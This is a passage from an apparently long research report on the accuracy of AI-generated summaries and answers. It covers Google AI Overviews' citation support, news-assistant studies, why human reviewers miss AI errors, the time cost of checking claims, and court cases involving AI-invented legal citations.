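- The cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%.

The 11.0% rate is probably too high. The researchers' software couldn't read social media pages, which made up 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Google also fills overviews for weather searches with live data, and the numbers had often changed by the time the software fetched the cited forecast. However, the model that split the overviews into facts missed about 17% of the facts in a sample that people checked by hand, and nobody knows how many of those had support.

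The independence formula underestimates the share of these overviews that had no unsupported claims. The average overview contained 13 claims. If each had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, only about 22% of overviews would be free of unsupported claims, but the actual share was 41.9%. Part of the gap arises because overviews vary in length, and very short ones are likely to have no unsupported claims. Unsupported claims were also concentrated in some overviews. In 205 overviews, the cited pages supported fewer than half the claims, and in 64 they supported none.

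### Right answers with the wrong sources

Google's AI Overviews have become more accurate, but they match their sources less often. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test that the AI company Oumi ran for the *New York Times*, using 4,326 searches based on the SimpleQA questions. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved them to Gemini 3. TechSpot reports that the share of searches in which the overview and its sources didn't match rose from 37% to 56% over the same period.

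Errors sometimes come from the source. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) mentions an overview about the Bob Marley Museum that cited a Wikipedia page giving two founding dates, 1986 and 1987. The article also says Google may write a new overview for every search, so the same question can get a right answer and, seconds later, a wrong one. Any error rate for the product therefore describes only the time when it was measured.

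In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker connection between overviews and their sources than Xu and colleagues did. In September 2026 they put 3,611 health questions to Google, all from HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. Only about half of the statements in the overviews had a citation that the team could check. The cited pages supported an estimated 57% of those statements, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, although none of the pages it cited gave that advice.

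The estimated share of statements without support was 43% in Agnoli and colleagues' study and 11% in Xu and colleagues'. The subject doesn't explain the difference, because health was the best category in Xu and colleagues' spring study, with support for 94.8% of claims, though that figure is based on only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues think that their longer, harder questions and different checker may be responsible, although their estimate already includes a correction for the checker's strictness. The definition of support probably matters as well. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, whereas Agnoli and colleagues looked for support only in the pages attached to the particular statement. This stricter test is closer to what a reader does when clicking on a link to check a sentence.

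The health study also used a judge model to mark each overview against the physicians' criteria. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Even for accuracy, missing content accounted for 89% of the lost points. The criteria are a little harsh on overviews because the physicians wrote them for longer chatbot answers.

The measured error rate depends heavily on how specific the grading criteria are, apparently because graders miss many errors when they don't know what to look for. On a general criterion, 93.4% of the overviews contained no factually incorrect information. For 2,065 questions, physicians had named a particular wrong or harmful claim to avoid, such as a recommendation to check a patient's blood every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of the overviews for those questions, 22.2% made at least one such claim.

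Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how accurate an overview's medical advice was and how well the cited pages supported it. Overviews with no citations scored about the same as overviews with them. Gemini may answer mostly from its training and add the links afterwards, but this study can't distinguish that from other explanations, such as out-of-date web pages.

### News questions

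The largest study of AI answers to news questions tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC and published it as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked each assistant the same 30 questions, mostly in their own languages. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any slant the assistant had added.

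They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, a figure that includes problems other than false statements. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and that category includes giving no source at all. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and missing context affected 14%. Gemini raised the overall rate, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants.

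One of Gemini's answers shows how several errors can come from one bad choice of source, which means they were not independent in the sense used in the compounding formula. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini relied on a satirical Radio France segment, presented the jokes as fact, changed the wording of a quotation, and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the material.

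Results also varied by question. Excluding sourcing issues, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, and 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The assistants had more trouble with fast-moving stories and disputed descriptions than with settled facts. A summary of a developing corporate takeover is more like the earthquake question than the World Cup question because the facts are still changing.

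The set-up may have increased sourcing errors somewhat, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users wouldn't include. The judges also had a stake in the results, since they worked for organisations whose content the assistants use, sometimes without permission. Still, bias doesn't easily explain which questions were easy and which were hard.

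The BBC had run a smaller version of the study a few months earlier. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two studies. Refusals also dropped, from 3% to 0.5%, and the EBU suggests that the assistants were now answering questions whether or not they could answer them well.

These figures describe products from mid-2025, and all four companies have changed their models since. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still relied on the same 45% and 31%.

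### What the rates imply for long reports

A research agent can write a report of 100 claims, about eight times as many as the average AI Overview. If its claims lacked support at the lowest estimated rate for AI Overviews, 5.3%, the report would contain about five unsupported claims on average. The chance of it containing no unsupported claims would be 0.4%, assuming each claim's support was independent of the others'. The true rate for agents could be lower, because they can read more before they write, or higher, because they work from condensed notes.

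Comparisons of such tools by citation accuracy depend on which claims the figure includes. If it is the share of *cited* claims that the cited page supports, a tool can improve its score by attaching fewer citations. In the health overviews, 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation, and the 57% support rate excluded them. The overviews had no citations for 17.6% of the high-risk questions, where an error could do the most harm, compared with 6.4% of the low-risk ones, although the contrast was weaker among short questions.

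### Do people do any better?

People make mistakes in summaries too, but most of the studies above didn't measure how a person would score on the same task. Vectara's and Google's leaderboards rank only models, and the studies of AI Overviews and news assistants graded only the software's output.

In the 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues, summaries written by BBC journalists were unfaithful to the source article about as often as the models' summaries. But the journalists were mostly adding background knowledge, while the models' additions were mostly wrong. The models in the study are also too old to show whether a current model does better or worse than a journalist.

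It also makes sense to compare a search tool with what the user would have read without it. Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility on a scale from 0 to 1. The sites that overviews cited averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for the full first page of ordinary results. However, many people read only the top few results, and the first result scored higher than the overviews' sources. In the health study, the pages behind the overviews scored slightly worse than the top five ordinary results on four of six measures of quality. So for a user who reads only the top results, switching to the overview probably makes little difference to the quality of the sources. But the user is then reading a model's account of a page instead of the page itself, and Xu and colleagues found that credible sources did little to prevent unsupported claims.

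A proper comparison would give people and models the same documents and length limit, and would hide from the graders who wrote what. It would also need graders who agree with one another, which is difficult. Agnoli and colleagues checked their judge model on 3,000 examples that physicians had already marked. The physicians' agreement with one another was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the model's agreement with the physicians was slightly higher, at 0.71.

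If people turned out to make just as many errors, that would be a good reason to let a model write the first draft. The draft would still need checking, because an error harms the reader just as much whether a person or a model made it.

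## Why do human reviewers miss the errors?

The usual safeguard is a person who reads the draft before it goes out, and that can work. *Fault Lines* (2026), a set of interviews about AI in the British public sector, includes the case of a social worker who asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary described something completely different, and she found out only because she read it. But reviewers also miss many errors. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In a survey covered by Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, 26% of executives said AI errors had reached their board or an outside audience.

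*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, in which 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time. But that could mean checking only one answer in ten, and people may overstate how often they check.

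### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. A reviewer who sees a return of 4.2% in the draft and 2.4% in the filing might assume the filing is out of date. Another reviewer may never open the filing because they trust the tool.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with suggestions labelled as AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Correcting a report also takes extra effort, because the reviewer has to find the right fact.

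*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tests whether a reviewer misses errors because it doesn't check or because it checks and accepts them anyway. The reviewer was an AI model, so the result is not direct evidence about people. The model reviewed short briefs on companies' quarterly results and could look up each figure in the filings. In one set of 40 drafts, 30% contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviewer fixed every error its lookups exposed, so false confidence let errors through only by reducing how much the reviewer checked. The same could easily happen to an analyst whose tool got the last fifty reports right.

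It's less clear how strongly automation bias affects professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on realistic tasks, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions had much weaker evidence for it. So experiments on online workers probably overstate the problem for an experienced accountant reviewing a familiar kind of report.

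Being a professional isn't full protection, however. Lijo reanalyses an experiment in which consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, although it looked like ordinary consulting work:

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

The consultants who received some guidance on using GPT-4 were the fastest group and the least accurate. GPT-4 is obsolete, and a current model might well get this task right, but the consultants' behaviour is still relevant to tasks that current models get wrong.

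Experience within a profession may also matter. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-drafted hospital notes. One draft recorded a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians used that draft to write a note, and all but the least experienced removed the false detail. One error and six physicians are too few to establish a pattern, but a study of accountants found something similar. Their software displayed a confidence score for each transaction. According to PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?*, experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low, while less experienced ones sometimes accepted the output anyway.

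### Polished prose

Language models write unsupported sentences as smoothly as supported ones, so reviewers can't find them by looking for clumsy writing. Readers often treat clumsiness as a sign of careless work, which is reasonable with human authors because someone who rushes the sentences may also have rushed the research.

In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists who commented on research summaries by people and by models associated grammatical errors, missing words and choppy prose with human authors, and "lack of mistakes" with AI. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) finds that people generally can't distinguish AI-generated content from human work better than chance, and that evaluators often considered AI-generated documents better. Some of those documents may really have been better,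 so the ratings don't prove that polish hides errors.

*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes nonsense of its sentence, so a reader can spot it without checking anything else, but the invented splint made sense in a note about an injury.

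A polished layout can mislead reviewers as much as polished prose can. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) had three people with experience in those jobs judge 132 financial PDFs in which an AI-driven tool had altered identity details. They raised a concern justified by the alteration in only 14 cases (10.6%). All 14 concerns came from comparing identifiers that disagreed with each other, and none came from how the page looked. The sample of three reviewers is tiny, the researchers work for Scam.ai, which develops fraud-detection products, and the task involved doctored statements rather than AI-written reports.

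### References that nobody opens

Citations can make checking a claim seem unnecessary. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because of what they found or because doubtful people are more likely to check.

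In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), each participant rated seven AI search answers, three of which contained an invalid reference. Most of the invalid links were broken, and the rest led to an irrelevant page. Across 5,495 ratings, neither kind had a detectable effect on people's trust in the answer or their willingness to share it. Clicking a broken link would have exposed it, so either few people clicked or those who did weren't bothered by what they found.

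The reassurance that citations give is often undeserved, as the study of health questions in Google's AI Overviews found. A report with fifty links looks better checked than one with five, but a reviewer would have to read fifty pages to verify its claims.

### Facts that aren't there

A reviewer checks a sentence in the draft by looking for support in the source. To find an omission, the reviewer has to read the whole source and ask whether each important fact made it into the draft, but the summary was supposed to make that reading unnecessary. *For the record* suggests that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent.

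The direct evidence for this is weaker than the argument for it. In the experiment with patient messages, physicians caught omissions about as often as they caught factual errors. Fox and colleagues take this to mean that people do miss omissions, but no more often than factual errors, although they caution that it was a single study of a different task from theirs. Physicians may also have an advantage because they know what a reply to a patient should contain, while someone reading a summary of an unfamiliar 200-page contract doesn't know what the summary should include.

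Not every omission matters. The audit of 50 hospital drafts found six omissions. Of the 36 notes that physicians had written by hand for those same cases, 21 left out the same item as the AI draft.

### Checking a summary from memory

People often review a summary of something they saw themselves, such as a meeting, by comparing it with what they remember. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) measured how often AI summaries of video contain errors, then ran an experiment to test whether reading a wrong summary changes the memory of people who have seen the video.

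The study used two animated clips of about 25 seconds, made with the graphics of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. In both, a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. The main difference is that one junction has a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each clip five times, producing 20 summaries in total. The prompt asked for at least 300 words of neutral fact, with no speculation.

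SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that every summary had between 7 and 21 errors and left something out. Critical inaccuracies appeared in 65% of them, less important inaccuracies in 90%, and invented material, such as extra pedestrians and vehicles, in 60%. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details, and 19 of the 20 omitted the collision itself.

For the memory experiment, 328 adults watched one of the clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and took a 12-question test with two possible answers to each question. Some summaries named the correct sign and others named the wrong one. Of the people who read an accurate summary, 83.6% remembered the sign correctly. Of those who read a misleading one, 44.8% did, which is about what guessing would produce. Participants hadn't forgotten the whole clip, as 96.6% of them correctly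 remembered whether it took place during the day or at night.

The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that this made no difference, and neither did participants' trust in AI or familiarity with it. In experiments described in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), evaluators did prefer identical texts when the label named a human author. But a lower opinion of a summary evidently doesn't stop its contents from mixing with a reader's own memories.

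The error counts come from two nearly identical animations of one event, one prompt and two models, so they don't give a general error rate for video summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is also a small model from 2025. Asking for 300 words about a 25-second clip may have encouraged padding, although that wouldn't explain why the collision was missing. In the memory experiment, the researchers made the misleading summaries by editing AI-written texts to swap the signs, so they didn't test whether leaving out the collision would make people forget it. The accurate summaries may also have refreshed people's memories, in which case the misleading ones caused only part of the 39-point gap.

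A second study suggests that reviewers are better protected if they look for errors or go back to the recording. In an experiment reported in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated police report, which contained false details for some of them. The false details impaired their memory of the incident and influenced how they saw it. Actively looking for errors and watching body-camera footage were both "largely effective" at reducing the harm. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the team's conference abstract, describes the protection as only partial.

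### What a full check costs

Even a careful, sceptical reviewer can run out of time. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get the same AI draft of a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. A manager who looks only at timesheets would prefer the second analyst, even though that brief still contains both errors.

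Suppose a report takes $H$ minutes to write by hand and $P$ minutes to produce with a model. If it contains $n$ claims and each takes $v$ minutes to check, the time saved is

$$H - P - nv$$

Checking every claim removes the whole saving once $v$ reaches $(H-P)/n$.

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, can supply rough values. Lijo gives its averages as 404 minutes for an expert to do a task and about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5 to draft it. If the task were a report of 100 claims, the break-even point would be about 4 minutes per claim:

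| Minutes to check one claim | Time to check all 100 | Time saved compared with writing by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour 40 minutes | About 5 hours |
| 2 | 3 hours 20 minutes | About 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 4 | 6 hours 40 minutes | None |
| 6 | 10 hours | A loss of about 3 hours 20 minutes |

Corrections take time too. If five claims are wrong and each takes 10 minutes to fix, the break-even point falls to about 3.5 minutes.

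Four minutes per claim is close to the speed measured in one study. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people without professional fact-checking tools check statistical claims in an article. They averaged 6 verdicts in 24.3 minutes. An expert might be faster, but these participants had AI assistance and the underlying data in front of them, whereas a reviewer may first have to find the source. Checking time also varies widely between claims. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that it depends on how new the claim is, what evidence is available, how much the reviewer knows and what is at stake, so the length of a text is a poor guide to how long it will take to check. A revenue figure might take 30 seconds to confirm in a filing, while a claim that no earlier study has tested a drug could take days.

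In GDPval, experts took an average of 109 minutes to review a model's work, or about 1.1 minutes per claim if the work contained 100 claims. They were judging its overall quality, which needn't involve tracing every statement to a source. Lijo calculates that even at that pace, GPT-5 could make the work at most 3.6 times faster if every draft were acceptable. A model that wrote instantly would raise the limit only to 3.7. Newer models may need fewer corrections, but someone still has to read the drafts. The ACLU, a civil liberties group critical of AI-written police reports, cites an early study that found the reports saved officers no time.

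Checking only some of a report's claims takes less time but lets errors through. If five of 100 claims are wrong, a reviewer who checks a random 50 will find two or three of the errors on average, and has only about a 3% chance of finding all five.

A full check can be worth doing even if it uses up all the time the tool saved. With five errors in 100 claims and 4 minutes per check, finding each error takes 80 minutes on average. That is too long for an internal memo that nobody will act on, but worthwhile for a client letter or a court filing, where a single false statement can easily lead to days of extra work. But if the check takes as long as the tool saved, the organisation might as well have had someone write the report by hand, which would at least have required that person to read the sources.

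### A book with a fact-checker

In May 2026 the filmmaker and author Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth. He had used ChatGPT and Claude in his research. By his account, he marked the AI-provided claims in his notes and sent them to a fact-checker affiliated with the publisher. Within a week of publication, after questions from the *New York Times*, he acknowledged that the book contained false and misattributed quotations that AI tools had invented.

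The journalist Kara Swisher and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett both objected to words the book attributed to them. Rosenbaum attributed a third quotation, from Meredith Broussard, to her book, but it came from a radio interview with her. A fourth, from the philosopher Lee McIntyre, contained several invented words, though he said it didn't misrepresent his views. This kind of error is particularly hard to catch because a reviewer who knows McIntyre's work would find nothing wrong with the idea.

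Rosenbaum's public account doesn't make clear whether the fact-checker approved the bad quotations or never received them. If he failed to mark some of them as AI-derived, even a diligent fact-checker might have had no particular reason to check them. Kyle Orland wrote in *Ars Technica* that fact-checkers are used to assuming an author has copied direct quotations word for word. Quotation marks can therefore reassure a reviewer, as a link can. *Wired*, which had published an excerpt, said its own fact-checking had verified every quotation in it.

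## What happens when unchecked text reaches a court?

Courts in England and the United States generally follow earlier decisions. A lawyer therefore supports a statement about the law by citing an authority, usually a case that decided the point. The judge and the opposing lawyer can't know every case, so they rely on whoever cites one to have read it. If a judge repeats a false authority in a ruling, other lawyers can cite that ruling, which does exist.

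Legal citations, like the invented dissertation titles described earlier, are easy for a language model to imitate because they follow a pattern of two names, a year, an abbreviation for the court and a number. But courts have a protection that most readers of reports lack, because the opposing side gains by finding mistakes. In most of the cases below, the opposing side found the errors.

### Three kinds of false authority

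The simplest error is citing a case that doesn't exist. The High Court's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) deals with a man who sued a London council for temporary housing. His barrister cited five non-existent cases, including "El Gendi v Camden". The reference number she gave for it belonged to a real case, a dispute over a charity's business rates. Someone who looked up only the number would have had to read the case name to notice the mismatch.

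An invented quotation attributed to a real case takes a little more work to expose, because the reviewer has to open the judgment and search for the words.

The hardest citation error to catch is a real case that doesn't support the point it is cited for, because the reviewer has to read and understand the judgment. The High Court describes a tax appeal in which a man used AI to help write his arguments. The cases he cited were real, so software that looks up references would have passed them, but the tribunal found that none supported the points he had used them for.

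One set of filings can contain all three errors. In a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank, which the High Court considered alongside *Ayinde*, a judicial assistant listed 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases didn't exist. The filings attributed one of those 18 to the judge who was handling the application. Many of the other 27 cases lacked the words quoted from them, didn't support the point they were cited for or had nothing to do with the application. A reviewer who checked only that each case existed would have passed 60% of the list.

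### From *Mata* to *Ayinde*

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023. A lawyer filed material written by ChatGPT, and neither the opposing lawyer nor the court could find seven of the cases it cited. When the court ordered copies, the lawyer asked ChatGPT to summarise the cases and submitted the results. This did not verify the cases, because a model that makes up a case can also make up its contents. Judge Castel called the legal analysis in one of the made-up cases "gibberish".

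In the *Mata v Avianca sanctions order*, Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. The lawyers' fault was to file fake opinions and then stand by them after the court had questioned them. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. (The High Court describes the penalty as $5,000 for each of the two lawyers and for their firm, but ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* gives $5,000 in all.)

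Castel also listed the harms of fake opinions. The opponent spends money exposing them, the court loses time, and the client may lose arguments that real cases would have supported. Someone who dislikes a genuine ruling may also pretend to doubt that it is real.

Two years later, the *Ayinde* case followed a similar course. The council's solicitor wrote that he couldn't find the five cases. The barrister drafted a reply, which the claimant's solicitors sent, calling the problems "cosmetic errors" and refusing to explain them. She denied using AI to prepare the document, though she later said she might have read AI-generated summaries in search results without realising what they were. The High Court had no evidence that the cases came from there. It concluded that either she had deliberately cited fake cases, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Both would be contempt of court. The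 judges chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and partly because her training and supervision also needed investigation.

In both cases before the High Court, someone had relied on someone else to check the citations. The law centre that instructed the barrister had never routinely verified barristers' citations. The solicitor in the Qatar case had relied on research by his client, who had used AI tools and trusted the results completely.

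False citations also reached the court in a Nevada lawsuit in 2026, although at least seven lawyers from a law firm and an advocacy group were on the case. Masnick (2026), in *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases*, quotes the judge's order at length. A local lawyer used AI to draft a motion, and six attorneys from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation were also on the case. He and one of the six said the centre's attorneys were supposed to double-check his citations. The opponent's reply pointed out the false ones in detail, but the centre's attorneys hadn't read it.

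### Errors in the judges' own rulings

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers found errors in them. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against CorMedix, a drug company. According to Grassley (2025), a letter from the senator who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, defence lawyers found that the ruling attributed to the defendants two quotations that weren't in its sources. The ruling also attributed quotations to cases that didn't contain them, and described lawsuits that courts had dismissed as having been allowed to proceed.

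Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the state's lawyers said his order named parties who weren't in the case, misquoted the law and referred to four people who didn't appear in it.

Both judges blamed unreviewed drafts. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research despite the judge's verbal ban. Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both judges normally put drafts through several rounds of review, including citation-checking software, but these two drafts went onto the public record without that review. The episodes are therefore weak evidence of how well the review works, but they show that a review process offers no protection if someone can publish a document before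 it is reviewed.

The CorMedix ruling stood for about three weeks. The Washington Times (2025) reports that, according to a defence lawyer, people had already cited it as precedent in other cases by the time the lawyer wrote to Judge Neals. Neals removed the ruling from the public docket so that nobody else would rely on it, then issued a new one in August that reached the same result. Grassley complained that the new ruling didn't mention the old one, but Neals quoted a footnote that did.

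Neals now has a written ban on using AI for legal research and drafting. Wingate requires a second clerk to review every draft, and staff must print each cited case from a legal database and attach it. The printing requirement makes it much harder to cite a nonexistent case, because the database would have no copy to print. It is less effective at catching a real case that doesn't support the point it is cited for, unless the second clerk reads the printout.

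### The Crown Prosecution Service

Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) describes the most recent English case, using dates from the High Court judgment. On 21 April 2026, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the public prosecutor for England and Wales, decided to continue prosecuting a boy for something he allegedly did when he was 11. Her written record referred three times to a 2024 decision called *R v J*, which doesn't exist. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later.

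The boy's lawyers received the record on 7 October, and by 15 October the prosecutor had signed a statement accepting that the citation was wrong. The false case had gone uncorrected inside the CPS for more than five months before the other side could read it.

The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that this case didn't contain the legal principles she had attributed to the nonexistent *R v J*. The judges didn't need to settle this. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) quotes their view that the real question was whether the principles were wrong in law. Several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the criticisms of the others. They called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but upheld the decision to prosecute.

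The judgment doesn't mention AI, but *The Guardian*, according to Bot Mutiny, understands that the false case came from an AI summary in an internet search. The CPS confirmed only that the error arose from internet research. It also said it has a strict policy that bars the use of AI for legal decisions and requires people to check AI output for accuracy. The policy may do little if staff don't think of a search engine as AI, an easy mistake when the summary appears above the ordinary results.

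The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) has admitted citing two invented cases in an extradition dispute. Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* reports that the cases first appeared in one CPS document and that a junior barrister then repeated them in another. Nobody noticed them when the court considered whether to allow the appeals. The barrister later questioned them, shortly before the other side did, and they did not affect the result. In Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, the CPS accepts that AI may have been the immediate source but blames "human error in the failure to verify".

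### "The law is right anyway"

People who cite fake cases often argue that their legal point is correct and that a real case must support it. The barrister in *Ayinde* compared her citations to a tin with the wrong label but the right contents. A taxpayer who cited nine invented tribunal decisions in 2023 couldn't see why it mattered, believing that there must be real decisions to the same effect.

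Sometimes no real case supports the point that an invented one was cited for. The barrister had written that the law "requires" a council to house someone who is waiting for a review, but the statute says only that a council "may" do so. Her invented cases supported a duty that didn't exist. In the Nevada lawsuit, an important argument in the motion was that a contract made under threat is automatically void, rather than one the victim can cancel. The "corrected" version still cited one non-existent case for this and one real case that didn't address it. The centre's attorney told the judge that the argument held up without them. At the same hearing, the client's new local lawyer admitted that he could find no Nevada law to support it.

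The CPS case ended differently because the judges found nothing wrong with the principles that the prosecutor had relied on, but they had to consider those principles themselves before they could say so. When a reviewer removes a false citation, the sentence it supported no longer has a source, so someone has to find one or delete the sentence. An Oregon court took the same view in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reports that the lawyers had deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law in place. The court held that this was not a correction and called it a coverup.

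### How many cases are there?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the main international list of these cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is usually not enough. The list covers invented citations and other invented material, and the outcome can be a warning rather than a penalty.

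MPR News (2025) gave the count as 206 in July 2025. By 10 October 2026 it was 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States. Vaquill downloaded the data and sorted the US entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%), and lawyers appeared in 587 (39%). The entries involving lawyers have risen steeply:

| Year | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
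| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

The British barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of UK cases. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) recalls knowing of only two or three cases in February 2025. By October 2026 the list had 100 entries, including suspected and disputed ones. People representing themselves accounted for 64% of the entries and lawyers for 18%, and the rest were mixed or unclear.

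Nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text, so these figures can't give an error rate. The split also doesn't show who is more careless. Self-represented people may use AI more because they can't afford a lawyer, and some don't know where to look up a case. The taxpayer with nine invented decisions hadn't heard of the free websites that publish judgments. The lists also miss errors that nobody noticed and decisions that courts never published. Some of the growth may come from judges and opponents looking harder for errors.

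A false citation doesn't prove that anyone used AI. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases cited in a criminal appeal. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the lawyer admitted checking too little and couldn't explain how the cases got there, but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court removed the citations and the arguments attached to them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. It didn't decide where the citations came from, so the ruling isn't evidence that AI produced them, although the lawyer's denial doesn't rule that out.

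Axis Intelligence, a company, listed the case as an AI incident in its tracker anyway. Its published rules exclude rulings that don't establish where false citations came from, and its entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial. The error is like citing a real case that doesn't support the point, because the source existed and was described accurately but was put in the wrong category.

### Tools made for lawyers

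Legal publishers sell research tools that search real case law before writing an answer, but these tools still make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* reports hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools, citing *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) by Varun Magesh and colleagues. The tests date from 2024, so the figures are too old to guide a choice of product now.

Court records from 2026 show that errors still reach filings by this route, though not how often. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a research tool from the publisher of Westlaw. The appeals court warned that the risk remains even when a trusted legal company supplies the tool. According to Vaquill, only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. These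 counts don't show which is safer, because they don't account for how much lawyers use each one. But a firm that bans only ChatGPT is still exposed to errors from other tools.

### What lawyers must check

In England, a lawyer who uses AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source before relying on them. The High Court listed several such sources, including the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' collection of judgments and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The duty also applies to a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research. The court told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to make sure their lawyers comply, and warned that it would ask about those steps in future cases.

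To reduce the risk, the tribunal in the AI-assisted tax appeal had suggested, among other things, asking the tool not to answer when it is unsure. The High Court didn't think this instruction would make a material difference.

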